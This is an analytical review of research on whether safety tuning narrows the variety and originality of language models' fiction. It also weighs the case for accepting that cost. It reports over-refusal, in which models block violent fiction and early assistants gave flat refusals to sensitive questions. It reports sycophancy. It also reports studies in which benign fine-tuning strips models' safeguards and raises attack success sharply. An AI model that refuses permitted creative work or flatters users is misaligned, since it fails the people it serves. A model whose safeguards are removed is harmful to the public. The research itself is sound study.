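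A human story resembles a model's story more than it resembles another human's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models converge on an average narrative, which would explain this. If human stories are points scattered around a centre, the average squared distance between two points is twice the average squared distance from a point to the centre. A model that always writes near the centre will therefore be closer to most writers than they are to each other. Each of its stories could seem perfectly human, but a collection of them would be dull because they would be so alike.

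The comparison is partly unfair to the models because the two human stories for a prompt are by different people, while a model's two stories are by the same model. One person who answered the same prompt twice might also repeat themselves. The resemblance between different models is harder to explain this way. In *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), the US news site Fingerlakes1.com reports that Cornell researchers collected 20,000 stories from four models, and more than half of them featured a lighthouse, often with a keeper called Elias.

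This study can't show how much of the sameness comes from post-training, because the researchers had to leave out the base version of OLMo 3 7B, which did not produce coherent stories and kept ignoring the word limit. OLMo's SFT version was the least repetitive of all ten models, and the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning repeated themselves more. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, made the SFT version's stories less alike but had little effect on the other two. Showing each model all the earlier stories and telling it to write something as different as possible helped little, and the results still resembled other models' stories far more than human ones.

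Not every study finds a loss. Thennal D K and Hatzel cite two that measured originality by the rarity of word sequences. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that alignment lowered the score considerably, but Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) found that post-training raised it. Saakyan and colleagues' work with professional writers gives reason to distrust this kind of measure, whether it shows a loss or a gain. Shypula and colleagues present a more serious challenge to the claim of a loss, since they found that tuned models often do better once bad answers are excluded. The incoherent OLMo base model is an extreme example of why bad answers need to be excluded.

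### Dark subjects, villains and tidy endings

These comparisons show little about how freely a model can write about cruelty, sex or violence, because West and Potts kept to everyday subjects and Thennal D K and Hatzel screened their stories for harmful content. But many people want such fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved some form of fiction. Users were especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica, although a small group of heavy users produced much of the total.

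Direct evidence of refusals in fiction is mostly anecdotal. Researchers at the University of Chicago analysed over a thousand Reddit posts about content moderation in generative AI tools. Users generally thought the tools blocked plainly malicious material well, but fiction writers complained that they also blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. We can't tell from the complaints how often this happens, because people post when something annoys them. We also can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter stopped the request. This matters for the choice between tuning and other safeguards, because a filter around a base model would stop the same story.

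Softening is harder to notice than refusal, since the user still gets a story. Some developers deliberately build it into their safety methods. *SHARD* (2026), a safety-tuning method, includes rules for rewriting requests that contain explicit content. For literary requests, the rules keep the legitimate purpose but turn graphic sexual detail into "neutral, non-arousing, clinical, or high-level language". Clinical language may suit a question about a novel, but it doesn't work in a love scene.

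The largest test of dark characters comes from Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*. They selected 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon from *Game of Thrones*. Leading chat models received a profile and a scene and had to play the character like an expert actor. Language models then marked every inconsistency with the character, from 1 for a minor one to 5 for a severe one. The score was

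$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where D is the sum of the deductions, D_m the largest single deduction, and T the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks once and makes one mistake of severity 3 scores 3.35.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The gap between paragons and villains amounts to about one extra point of deduction per character. The models had the most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often portrayed subtle villains as merely aggressive. Changing the prompt from "You are the character" to "You are playing the role" made almost no difference.

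The scores don't establish Yi and colleagues' hypothesis that safety alignment causes the problem. The chat models had been through every kind of post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety tuning from the rest. Villains also made up only 2.6% of portrayals in the collection from which the researchers drew their characters. If they are as rare in training text, models have had less chance to learn to portray them. Scores fell most, by 0.43, between flawed characters and egoists, and by only another 0.09 between egoists and villains. A selfish character is no danger to anyone, so this looks more like a general tendency towards niceness than avoidance of harm. The judges were also language models, and their scores may reflect a bias about how a villain should talk.

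*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (Li, Qu and Chang, 2026) tested whether a writing assistant moralises, in a much smaller experiment. The researchers held 24 writing sessions with one of Google's Gemini models, one for each combination of four literary forms and six subjects. Three subjects were dark or negative (a serial killer, a narcissist, a virus) and three were harmless, such as making breakfast. At one point in each session, the user wanted the hero to realise that only a lie could save the day. The three researchers judged by majority vote that the model moralised in six sessions and toned down the writing in five.

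Li, Qu and Chang describe such habits as frequent by-products of safety alignment. But the model moralised in five of the twelve sessions on harmless subjects and only one of the twelve on dark ones, the opposite of what we would expect if that were the cause. With so few sessions, the difference may be due to chance. The request that tested for toning down asked for slang, which has little to do with dark material. They also did not compare models with different amounts of safety training.

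Models also tend to resolve what human writers leave open. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, compared the protagonists of 200 human stories from Reddit with those of 4,400 stories that eight models wrote from prompts matched to the human stories. A language model classified each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as complex or simple, and transparent or opaque. In an earlier test, expert annotators had agreed only moderately on these labels, with a kappa of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

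Most of the human stories left something about the protagonist unsettled at the end, while most of the models' stories settled everything. The models' protagonists were also more often stock types, and they changed more over the course of the story. Both humans and models overwhelmingly wrote coherent protagonists whose thoughts and motives were clear to the reader. Models with at least 14 billion parameters wrote much the same kinds of character as smaller models.

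Brei and colleagues' experiment could not show whether safety training caused these results, because they included no base models and did not vary the amount of safety training. A test would have needed versions of one model that differed only in that training. An automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *UNC研究：AI小说角色刻画单调，缺乏神秘感* (2026), still named AI safety policies as a main cause. Brei and colleagues do say that the models "play it safe" by tying up loose ends, but they mean artistic caution.

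A larger study by the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind found a similar tidiness in more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. The AI stories over-explained their themes and kept to a single line of plot, while human writers left their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous. A model is no safer for always saying whether a story's hero was right to lie, because a story that leaves the question open gives nobody the means to do harm. Even so, the loss of moral ambiguity would be the easiest creative loss to mistake for a safety measure.

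## Whether safety tuning is the cause

Behnam Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* suggests using base models where creativity matters most, and aligned models where safety and consistency do. Both the subtitle and the advice assume that making the models safer is what reduced their creativity. But the experiments compared base models with chat models, so they can't show which part of post-training narrowed the output. The narrowing might even begin in pretraining.

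### What reward does to the odds

Preference tuning and safety tuning often share one objective, reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, taken here for simplicity to be the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible solution, which can also be explained in words.

Suppose a developer could move a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The move gains reward if the second answer scores higher. It also costs a penalty, which grows as that answer rises above its original probability. At the optimum no such move helps, so the reward minus the penalty on the next sliver must be the same for every answer. Apart from a constant, that penalty is β times the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The logarithm must therefore equal the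 reward divided by β, plus a constant that all the answers share. Undoing the logarithm gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In one example, a base model can open a story in three ways. At β = 0.5, the reward factors, e^(r/β), are e², e¹ and e⁰, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 3.69, 0.82 and 0.20, and dividing each by the total of 4.71 gives the new probabilities.

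| Opening | Reward | Base probability | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

Two people who each ask the base model for an opening get different ones 62% of the time. Training at β = 0.5 lowers that to 35%. Training at β = 0.1 lowers it to less than 1%, so almost nobody will see opening B, even though it may be nearly as good as A.

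The reward in this calculation isn't specific to harm and could measure politeness, spelling or how tidy the plot is. A reward that measured only harm would give three harmless openings the same score, so their factors would be equal and their probabilities would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If there were also harmful openings, they would lose probability, and the harmless ones would gain it in proportion to what they already had. In principle, a developer could therefore train a model not to write dangerous text without reducing the variety of its other stories.

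Real training may fall short of this ideal. A reward model trained to detect harm may score a story about a poisoner slightly below one about a baker, even if both are harmless. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 is enough to multiply the odds of the baker story relative to the poisoner story by about 2.7.

Training may also narrow a model's output when every acceptable answer earns the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that simply pass or fail an answer. The ideal result spreads probability over all the passing answers, but a real model may be unable to represent that spread and can instead learn to repeat one of them. The paper predicts that training will drift towards fewer and fewer passing answers when β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement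 Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. If these analyses are right, safety training can narrow a model's harmless output too, but so can training on mathematics or on raters' preferences.

### The taste for familiar text

Human raters may add a bias of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, draw on psychological research that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

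$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that depends only on the request and so cancels out. Here r_true is how well the answer does the task, and p_ref measures how typical it is, since a base model gives high probability to the kind of text it has seen most. If α is above zero, raters give typical answers extra credit. Substituting this reward into the earlier formula gives

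$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. A power above 1 makes the likely answers more likely and the unlikely ones less likely.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of assistant answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. The uncertainty was 0.07 in both cases, so the bias is clearly above zero.

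Now suppose the three story openings are equally good. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 2.14 and the probabilities become 0.68, 0.23 and 0.10. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and they become 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002. The first opening is then chosen almost every time, only because it was originally the most common. These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any real model will behave, because the estimate of α used average probabilities per token and the scale of rewards varies between systems.

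Part of the measured bias may be good judgement, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is often predictable. The evidence also concerns ordinary assistant answers, not fiction. Still, if raters reward typical wording even slightly, the effect should matter most in fiction, because many different stories can satisfy the same request equally well. Raters could have this effect without seeing a harmful request. Sourati et al. (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. They also note that collapse isn't inevitable, since some models give more varied answers than the human data they are supposed to match.

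### Lighthouses and preference data

A bias towards the familiar doesn't obviously explain why so many AI stories have a lighthouse in them. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, the Cornell researchers Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find out where the habit came from. They had collected those 20,000 stories by asking four assistants, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write or tell a story, with no other instructions. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one is "lighthouse", and the others are occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian.

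The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the words. They also checked 2,700 contemporary novels. The table shows how often three of the words occur per million words.

| Word | AI stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
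| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The words are rare in novels and in pretraining text. They are more common in post-training fiction, but still far too rare for a model that copied its training data to use them so often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contain any of the 11 words.

The paper's abstract points to preference data, and the counts give this some support. The words occur in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. But the body of the paper concludes that the words' frequency at any training stage can't explain the habit. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred story where the data came in pairs. If the rejected stories feature Elias just as often, training on the pairs wouldn't teach a model to favour him. Preference data is a plausible cause, but the study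 doesn't establish it.

Hamilton and Mimno also raise the possibility that safety is involved. Much of the fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, and some of it is crude or sexual. Training might teach a model to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, leaving it with the blandest stories in the data. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, for example, contains neither. They leave this idea for future work. Even if it is right, part of the explanation would be the avoidance of copyrighted characters, which protects developers from lawsuits but has little to do with preventing harm to the public.

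The 11 words are most concentrated in stories from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, where 22.8% contain at least one. But WildGuardMix supplied only 101 stories, so that is about 23 stories, compared with about 340 from a dataset that teaches models to obey several instructions at once. Safety examples therefore account for very few of the lighthouse stories that OLMo 3 saw, though they may still have shaped the habit in other ways.

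### What the base model already prefers

Peter West, who co-wrote the study in which base models beat aligned ones at poetry, has since co-written *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which traces the sameness of models' answers to pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West first compared the stages of post-training in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models by drawing 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and measuring how similar the answers were. After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests produced the most repetitive answers after SFT and at the end of post-training.

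This conflicts with the stage-by-stage work on OLMo's fiction, where the biggest loss of stylistic variety came between SFT and DPO. Answers can share an idea and still differ in style, so both results may be right. Fortier and colleagues also left base models out of this comparison, because getting a usable answer from one requires a special prompt. So the high similarity after SFT doesn't by itself show how much of it existed before SFT.

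To see what SFT adds, they next tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they asked the tuned model for metaphors on those topics, it favoured a particular comparison for four of the five, although no training example had supplied one.

Then they added a single metaphor for each topic. If it used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92% of later answers. If it used the sixth most common comparison, the figure was 1 to 12%. They also tried food metaphors that the model would never produce on its own, such as "Time is a sandwich", but the model didn't adopt any of them. After training on the sandwich metaphor, it still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

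SFT can introduce a new recurring idea if the training data repeats it, though one example is enough for an idea the model already tends to produce. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but can't introduce it. However, their own follow-up contradicts the strong version of this claim. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the training set, which was less than 1% of the examples.

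The most direct evidence comes from models without tuning. When the researchers gave the Llama base model the words "Here is a metaphor about time", it produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. With the same prompt, OLMo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3's did so in 76%.

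Four words of assistant-style courtesy were enough to produce the kind of sameness usually blamed on alignment, so safety tuning can't be necessary for it. But the effect varied by topic, and the most common image for nostalgia appeared in only 16% of Qwen3's answers and 31% of OLMo 3's. A recent base model that becomes predictable after "Happy to help" may also be imitating text from earlier assistants in its pretraining data, in which case some of the sameness came from other companies' post-training. Fortier and colleagues didn't analyse the pretraining text, so they can't rule this out.

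Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found a similar pattern with random numbers in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They worded each of 15 random-choice tasks in 100 ways. The number a base model chose most often changed with the wording. After SFT, nearly all the wordings produced the same pattern of choices, which closely matched what the base model had produced for one of the wordings. Later training mostly made the most common choices more probable. On this account, a base model contains many possible speakers and SFT selects one. This reduces variety even if the chosen speaker isn't especially cautious.

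Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put more of the blame on tuning. They asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured what share of the answers would have to change to match the request. The average error was about 0.20 for three base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their tuned versions. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage of tuning, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Mistral 7B, one of the three tuned models, had SFT but no RLHF according to its public description, and its error was still more than double that of its base model.

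Jang and colleagues also checked whether any further training would have the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, mainly for programming, had an error of 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203. The version trained to follow instructions had an error of 0.540, so the narrowing came from training the model to be an assistant rather than from extra pretraining. This is compatible with Fortier and colleagues' results if the model acquires its favourites in pretraining and post-training makes it produce them more consistently.

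### Reconciling the river with the lighthouse

Fortier and colleagues found that one unnatural example has no effect, but Hamilton and Mimno found that a small share of post-training stories seems to have an enormous effect. Repetition may explain some of the difference. The lighthouse vocabulary appeared in thousands of stories, about 4% of OLMo 3's post-training fiction, and a smaller share was enough to teach a model the sandwich metaphor. The comparison is loose because the copies of the sandwich example were identical and answered the exact question the researchers later asked.

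Alternatively, the base model may already have been likely to produce these stories when writing as a helpful assistant telling a wholesome story to a stranger, even if their typical words are rare in pretraining text as a whole. Hamilton and Mimno counted words across the whole text, which wouldn't reveal such a tendency. Fortier and colleagues' preliminary analysis likewise found that the frequency of an idea in pretraining text didn't predict whether a model would settle on it. When they asked the Qwen3 base model for a metaphor about hope, with the assistant-style opening, its most common answer was a lighthouse.

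Preference tuning could then have made these words much more common. Suppose a model after SFT uses one of the 11 words in 3% of its stories, and raters score those stories half a point higher than others. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies their odds by about 148, and they become 82% of the output. The half point is invented, but the example shows how a rare habit could become dominant without making up most of the data at any stage.

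Researchers could test this explanation by giving OLMo 3's base model the opening "Sure! Happy to help. Here is a story" a few thousand times and counting the stories that contain lighthouses. If many did, the habit came from pretraining and tuning exposed it. If few did, repeating the count after SFT and after DPO would show when the lighthouses appeared. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only finished assistants, and Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors instead of stories.

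### The mix of training examples

Another study of OLMo 3 suggests that the choice of training examples matters as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two sets of models that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. The Think models learned to reason from about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the Think model as it was after SFT, then went through another round of SFT on examples from a broader range of sources.

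Across 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and another 4% during DPO. Instruct was 38% below the base model after its own SFT and lost a further 23% during DPO. Instruct's SFT, the second round, had restored some of the variety that the first round removed, which is hard to explain if SFT always narrows a model. The Think and Instruct models ended up with similar shares of the original variety, 34% and 38%.

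For stories, the base model's 16 answers to a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. For the finished Think and Instruct models, the figure was about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with only reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety across all tasks and nearly all of it for stories, but their stories were no better than the base model's. This is probably because their rewards didn't concern creative writing. So reinforcement learning doesn't reduce variety in every kind of output, and its effect on fiction seems to depend on whether the reward favors some stories over others.

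The study does not show whether safety training caused the loss of variety. The models that kept their variety were trained without SFT and DPO, so they missed any safety examples in those stages along with the rest of the training.

### What developers choose to improve

A model's fiction can also get worse because nobody was working on it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company's executives said early customers had praised its programming and use of software tools. Users soon complained that its prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model that OpenAI had promoted partly for its writing. When a questioner raised these complaints at a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam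 Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

Altman said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected other things. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reported the same remarks. Altman hoped that later models in the series would write much better than GPT-4.5, and didn't suggest they would need to be less safe.

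This is one executive's explanation, not an experiment, and the users were complaining about clarity, which is different from variety or originality. But both models were finished assistants with safety training, so having that training can't by itself explain why the newer one wrote worse. When a model's writing becomes duller after an update, the cause may be the developer's decision about where to focus its effort.

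### Removing safety behaviour on its own

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model, with safety examples included in only one copy's training, and compare the fiction they write. No such experiment appears to have been published. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) came closest with a side experiment in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, in which they tried to remove safety behaviour from models that had already been trained.

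Their main target was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave 400 requests to tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, adding the instruction "You are a sycophantic assistant" to each request. They then removed the instruction and trained each model to be less likely to give its own flattering answers. For comparison, they did the same with 400 harmful requests and the instruction "You are a safe model", and with answers the models gave as "a helpful assistant".

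They trained a small model to judge fiction by predicting which of two stories Reddit users would prefer. It compared stories from each altered model with stories from the original, so a win rate of 50% means no change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a separate creative-writing score.

| Behaviour removed | Llama, writing score | Llama, win rate | Qwen, writing score | Qwen, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
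| None | 40.20 | – | 31.06 | – |
| Sycophancy | 41.99 | 88.20% | 34.23 | 70.45% |
| "Safe model" answers | 41.09 | 56.75% | 18.03 | 28.80% |
| "Helpful assistant" answers | 20.27 | 4.50% | 18.28 | 46.15% |

If safety behaviour reduced creativity, removing it should improve the stories. Removing it improved Llama's stories slightly but made Qwen's much worse. Removing sycophancy improved both models' stories, which fits the idea that sycophancy reduces creativity more than safety behaviour does.

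But the experiment is too weak to rule out safety tuning as the cause. Ling and colleagues don't report how much less safe the altered models became, so the procedure may have removed very little safety behaviour. It can also damage a model in other ways. Llama won only 4.5% of its comparisons after being trained against ordinary helpful answers, and Qwen's poor results after safety removal could reflect similar damage. Removing safety behaviour from a finished model also isn't the same as never training the model to have it. Finally, all these scores are for individual stories, so they would miss a change in how much a model repeats itself across stories.

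The sycophancy result is also much less dramatic than the win rates suggest, since Claude's scores rose by only 1.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. In a separate test by Ling and colleagues using factual questions, the rate at which Llama accepted a user's wrong answer fell from 41.0% to 38.7%, and Qwen's rate fell from 63.6% to 56.5%. The model whose stories improved more had become only slightly less willing to agree with a mistake. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, however, Llama changed more than Qwen did. The researchers say they haven't established that less sycophancy causes more creativity.

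Other studies don't test fiction, but they show how safety data could narrow a model. The requests in such data are varied, but the answers repeat phrases like "I'm sorry, but". *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) finds that models trained on these repetitive answers tend to refuse harmless requests as well. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced a stock refusal with 15 different phrasings and kept the explanations that went with it. Models trained this way complied with more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Training on the explanations alone, without a refusal sentence, worked better still.

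Some of Anthropic's early models had an extreme form of this problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how they gave the same exaggerated reply to any even remotely sensitive question. To collect data on harm, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers. A flat refusal is easy to learn, and few answers are less harmful, so training pushed the models towards refusing. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of requests that called for help.

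In this case, training against harm did flatten the output, and changing the balance of the training reduced the effect. The effect was mostly on sensitive subjects, so a novelist would notice it when asking for a murder scene. It doesn't explain why a model compares time to a river or puts a lighthouse in a story when it could have written about anything.

Researchers have most of what they need to run the missing experiment, which would compare the same model trained with and without safety data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) measured both safety and diversity after training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 9,700 ordinary examples and 10,800 safety examples. They compared training methods but used the safety data in all of them. Repeating the work with the safety examples replaced by enough ordinary ones to keep the amount of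 training equal would show what the safety data contributes. Such a comparison is also feasible with larger models. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two versions of a reasoning model that differed only in the style of their safety training.

The choice of story prompts would matter as much as the choice of models. Prompts about breakfast and coffee will show an effect only if safety data narrows everything a model writes, not just what it writes about violence, sex or crime. A fair test needs prompts on both kinds of subject, many stories per prompt, and readers to judge whether the extra variety is any good.

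## The argument for accepting the cost

Developers have to decide what to release without the result of that experiment, and the largest ones have chosen tuned models. West and Potts observe that the vast majority of people who use language models only deal with aligned ones. Some companies openly accept that caution makes their products less useful. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). Anthropic made a similar choice with its model Claude Fable 5.1. It wanted a wide safety margin against cyberattacks, so its classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse, block some harmless requests.

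Neither company was discussing the variety of stories or poems. The argument for accepting a creative cost extends their reasoning to fiction, and it needs four premises:

1. An untuned model, offered to the public, would cause serious harm.
2. Tuning prevents much of that harm.
3. Nothing else is ready to do the same job at scale.
4. The creative loss is smaller than the harm prevented, and easier to repair.

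Even West and Potts advocate only "the deployment of safe systems to the general public", and they say their results don't imply that companies should make large, untested base models widely available. That commits them to something close to the first premise, but not to the view that current tuning is the right way to make a model safe.

### What an untuned model would do

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that 44% of attacks on a standard base model succeeded. Some base models already refuse many harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with a stock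 phrase such as "I cannot", so they probably missed some refusals.

Two of the three base models came out after ChatGPT, and their pretraining data may have included its refusals. But the third, the first version of Meta's Llama, learned only from web text collected before ChatGPT existed, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. In a follow-up test, Pythia, an older and openly documented base model, refused only 13%. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help.

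Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's answers. That instability is itself a problem for a public product, because a developer can't use a 48% refusal rate on one prompt layout to predict what will happen with the layouts that millions of users invent.

Base models may be too clumsy to be very dangerous now, but this protection should shrink as they improve. GPT-3, for example, was no help with shoplifting, while the tuned InstructGPT was. Some of the answers that Kissane and colleagues didn't count as refusals were also of little use, since the weaker models often repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. But OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company was describing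 the finished model, so we can't tell how much of this skill its base model has.

Other harms don't require much skill. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users, as CTV News reported. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) gives a later figure of 1.2 billion a week, but notes that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those rates still hold, a billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million people in the first group and 700,000 in the second, with some overlap. The estimates are rough, because any system for detecting something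 this rare will flag many people by mistake.

A base model might continue a despairing conversation in the same tone, because such texts often continue that way. No published trial appears to have tested an untuned model with people in distress, for ethical reasons. The first premise is therefore very plausible, but nobody knows how much harm an untuned model would do.

### What tuning prevents

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from comparing the same models before and after tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, the attack success rate fell from 44% to nearly zero after instruction tuning in which about 10% of the examples were refusals. Those refusals seem to matter more than the rest of the tuning. *Refuse without Refusal* found that one publicly released model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests despite instruction tuning.

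Much of the creative loss may come from parts of post-training that don't prevent harm, and the argument can't justify that part of the loss by pointing to the harm that alignment prevents.

OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations shows how much targeted training can change a model that has already had general tuning. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad answers, then post-trained GPT-5 again and changed the product around it. An automatic grader scored the old and new versions on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Clinicians separately compared the new version with GPT-4o, an earlier model.

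| Subject of the conversation | Acceptable answers, old GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, new GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians found smaller gains than the automatic scores might suggest, although the two comparisons used different earlier models. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65 to 80% less common in real use. All these models were tuned, so the figures don't show how a base model would have done. They also measure how often answers are bad, and some people who get a bad answer come to no harm. Even so, it is hard to believe that a change this large affects none of a billion users.

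### Safety that wears off

A more serious objection is that much of this safety can disappear when somebody trains the model further. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers, with anything related to safety removed, and then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the originals did.

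The size of the effect is hard to measure precisely. In the most extreme case, two runs with the same data and settings produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference due only to chance in training and in sampling the answers. When Fraser and colleagues trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than when they trained it on human-written answers. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from further training itself.

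In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of harmless examples could raise its attack success rate from 6% to 75%. Extra safety tuning beforehand reduced the initial rate to zero but didn't stop the fine-tuning from raising it sharply. The same fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%, a smaller loss than the one in safety. A method that restricts which changes training can make kept the attack success rate at 2% with the small set, but the rate reached 45% with a much larger one.

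Not all fine-tuning has this effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of these failures, while training on mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact.

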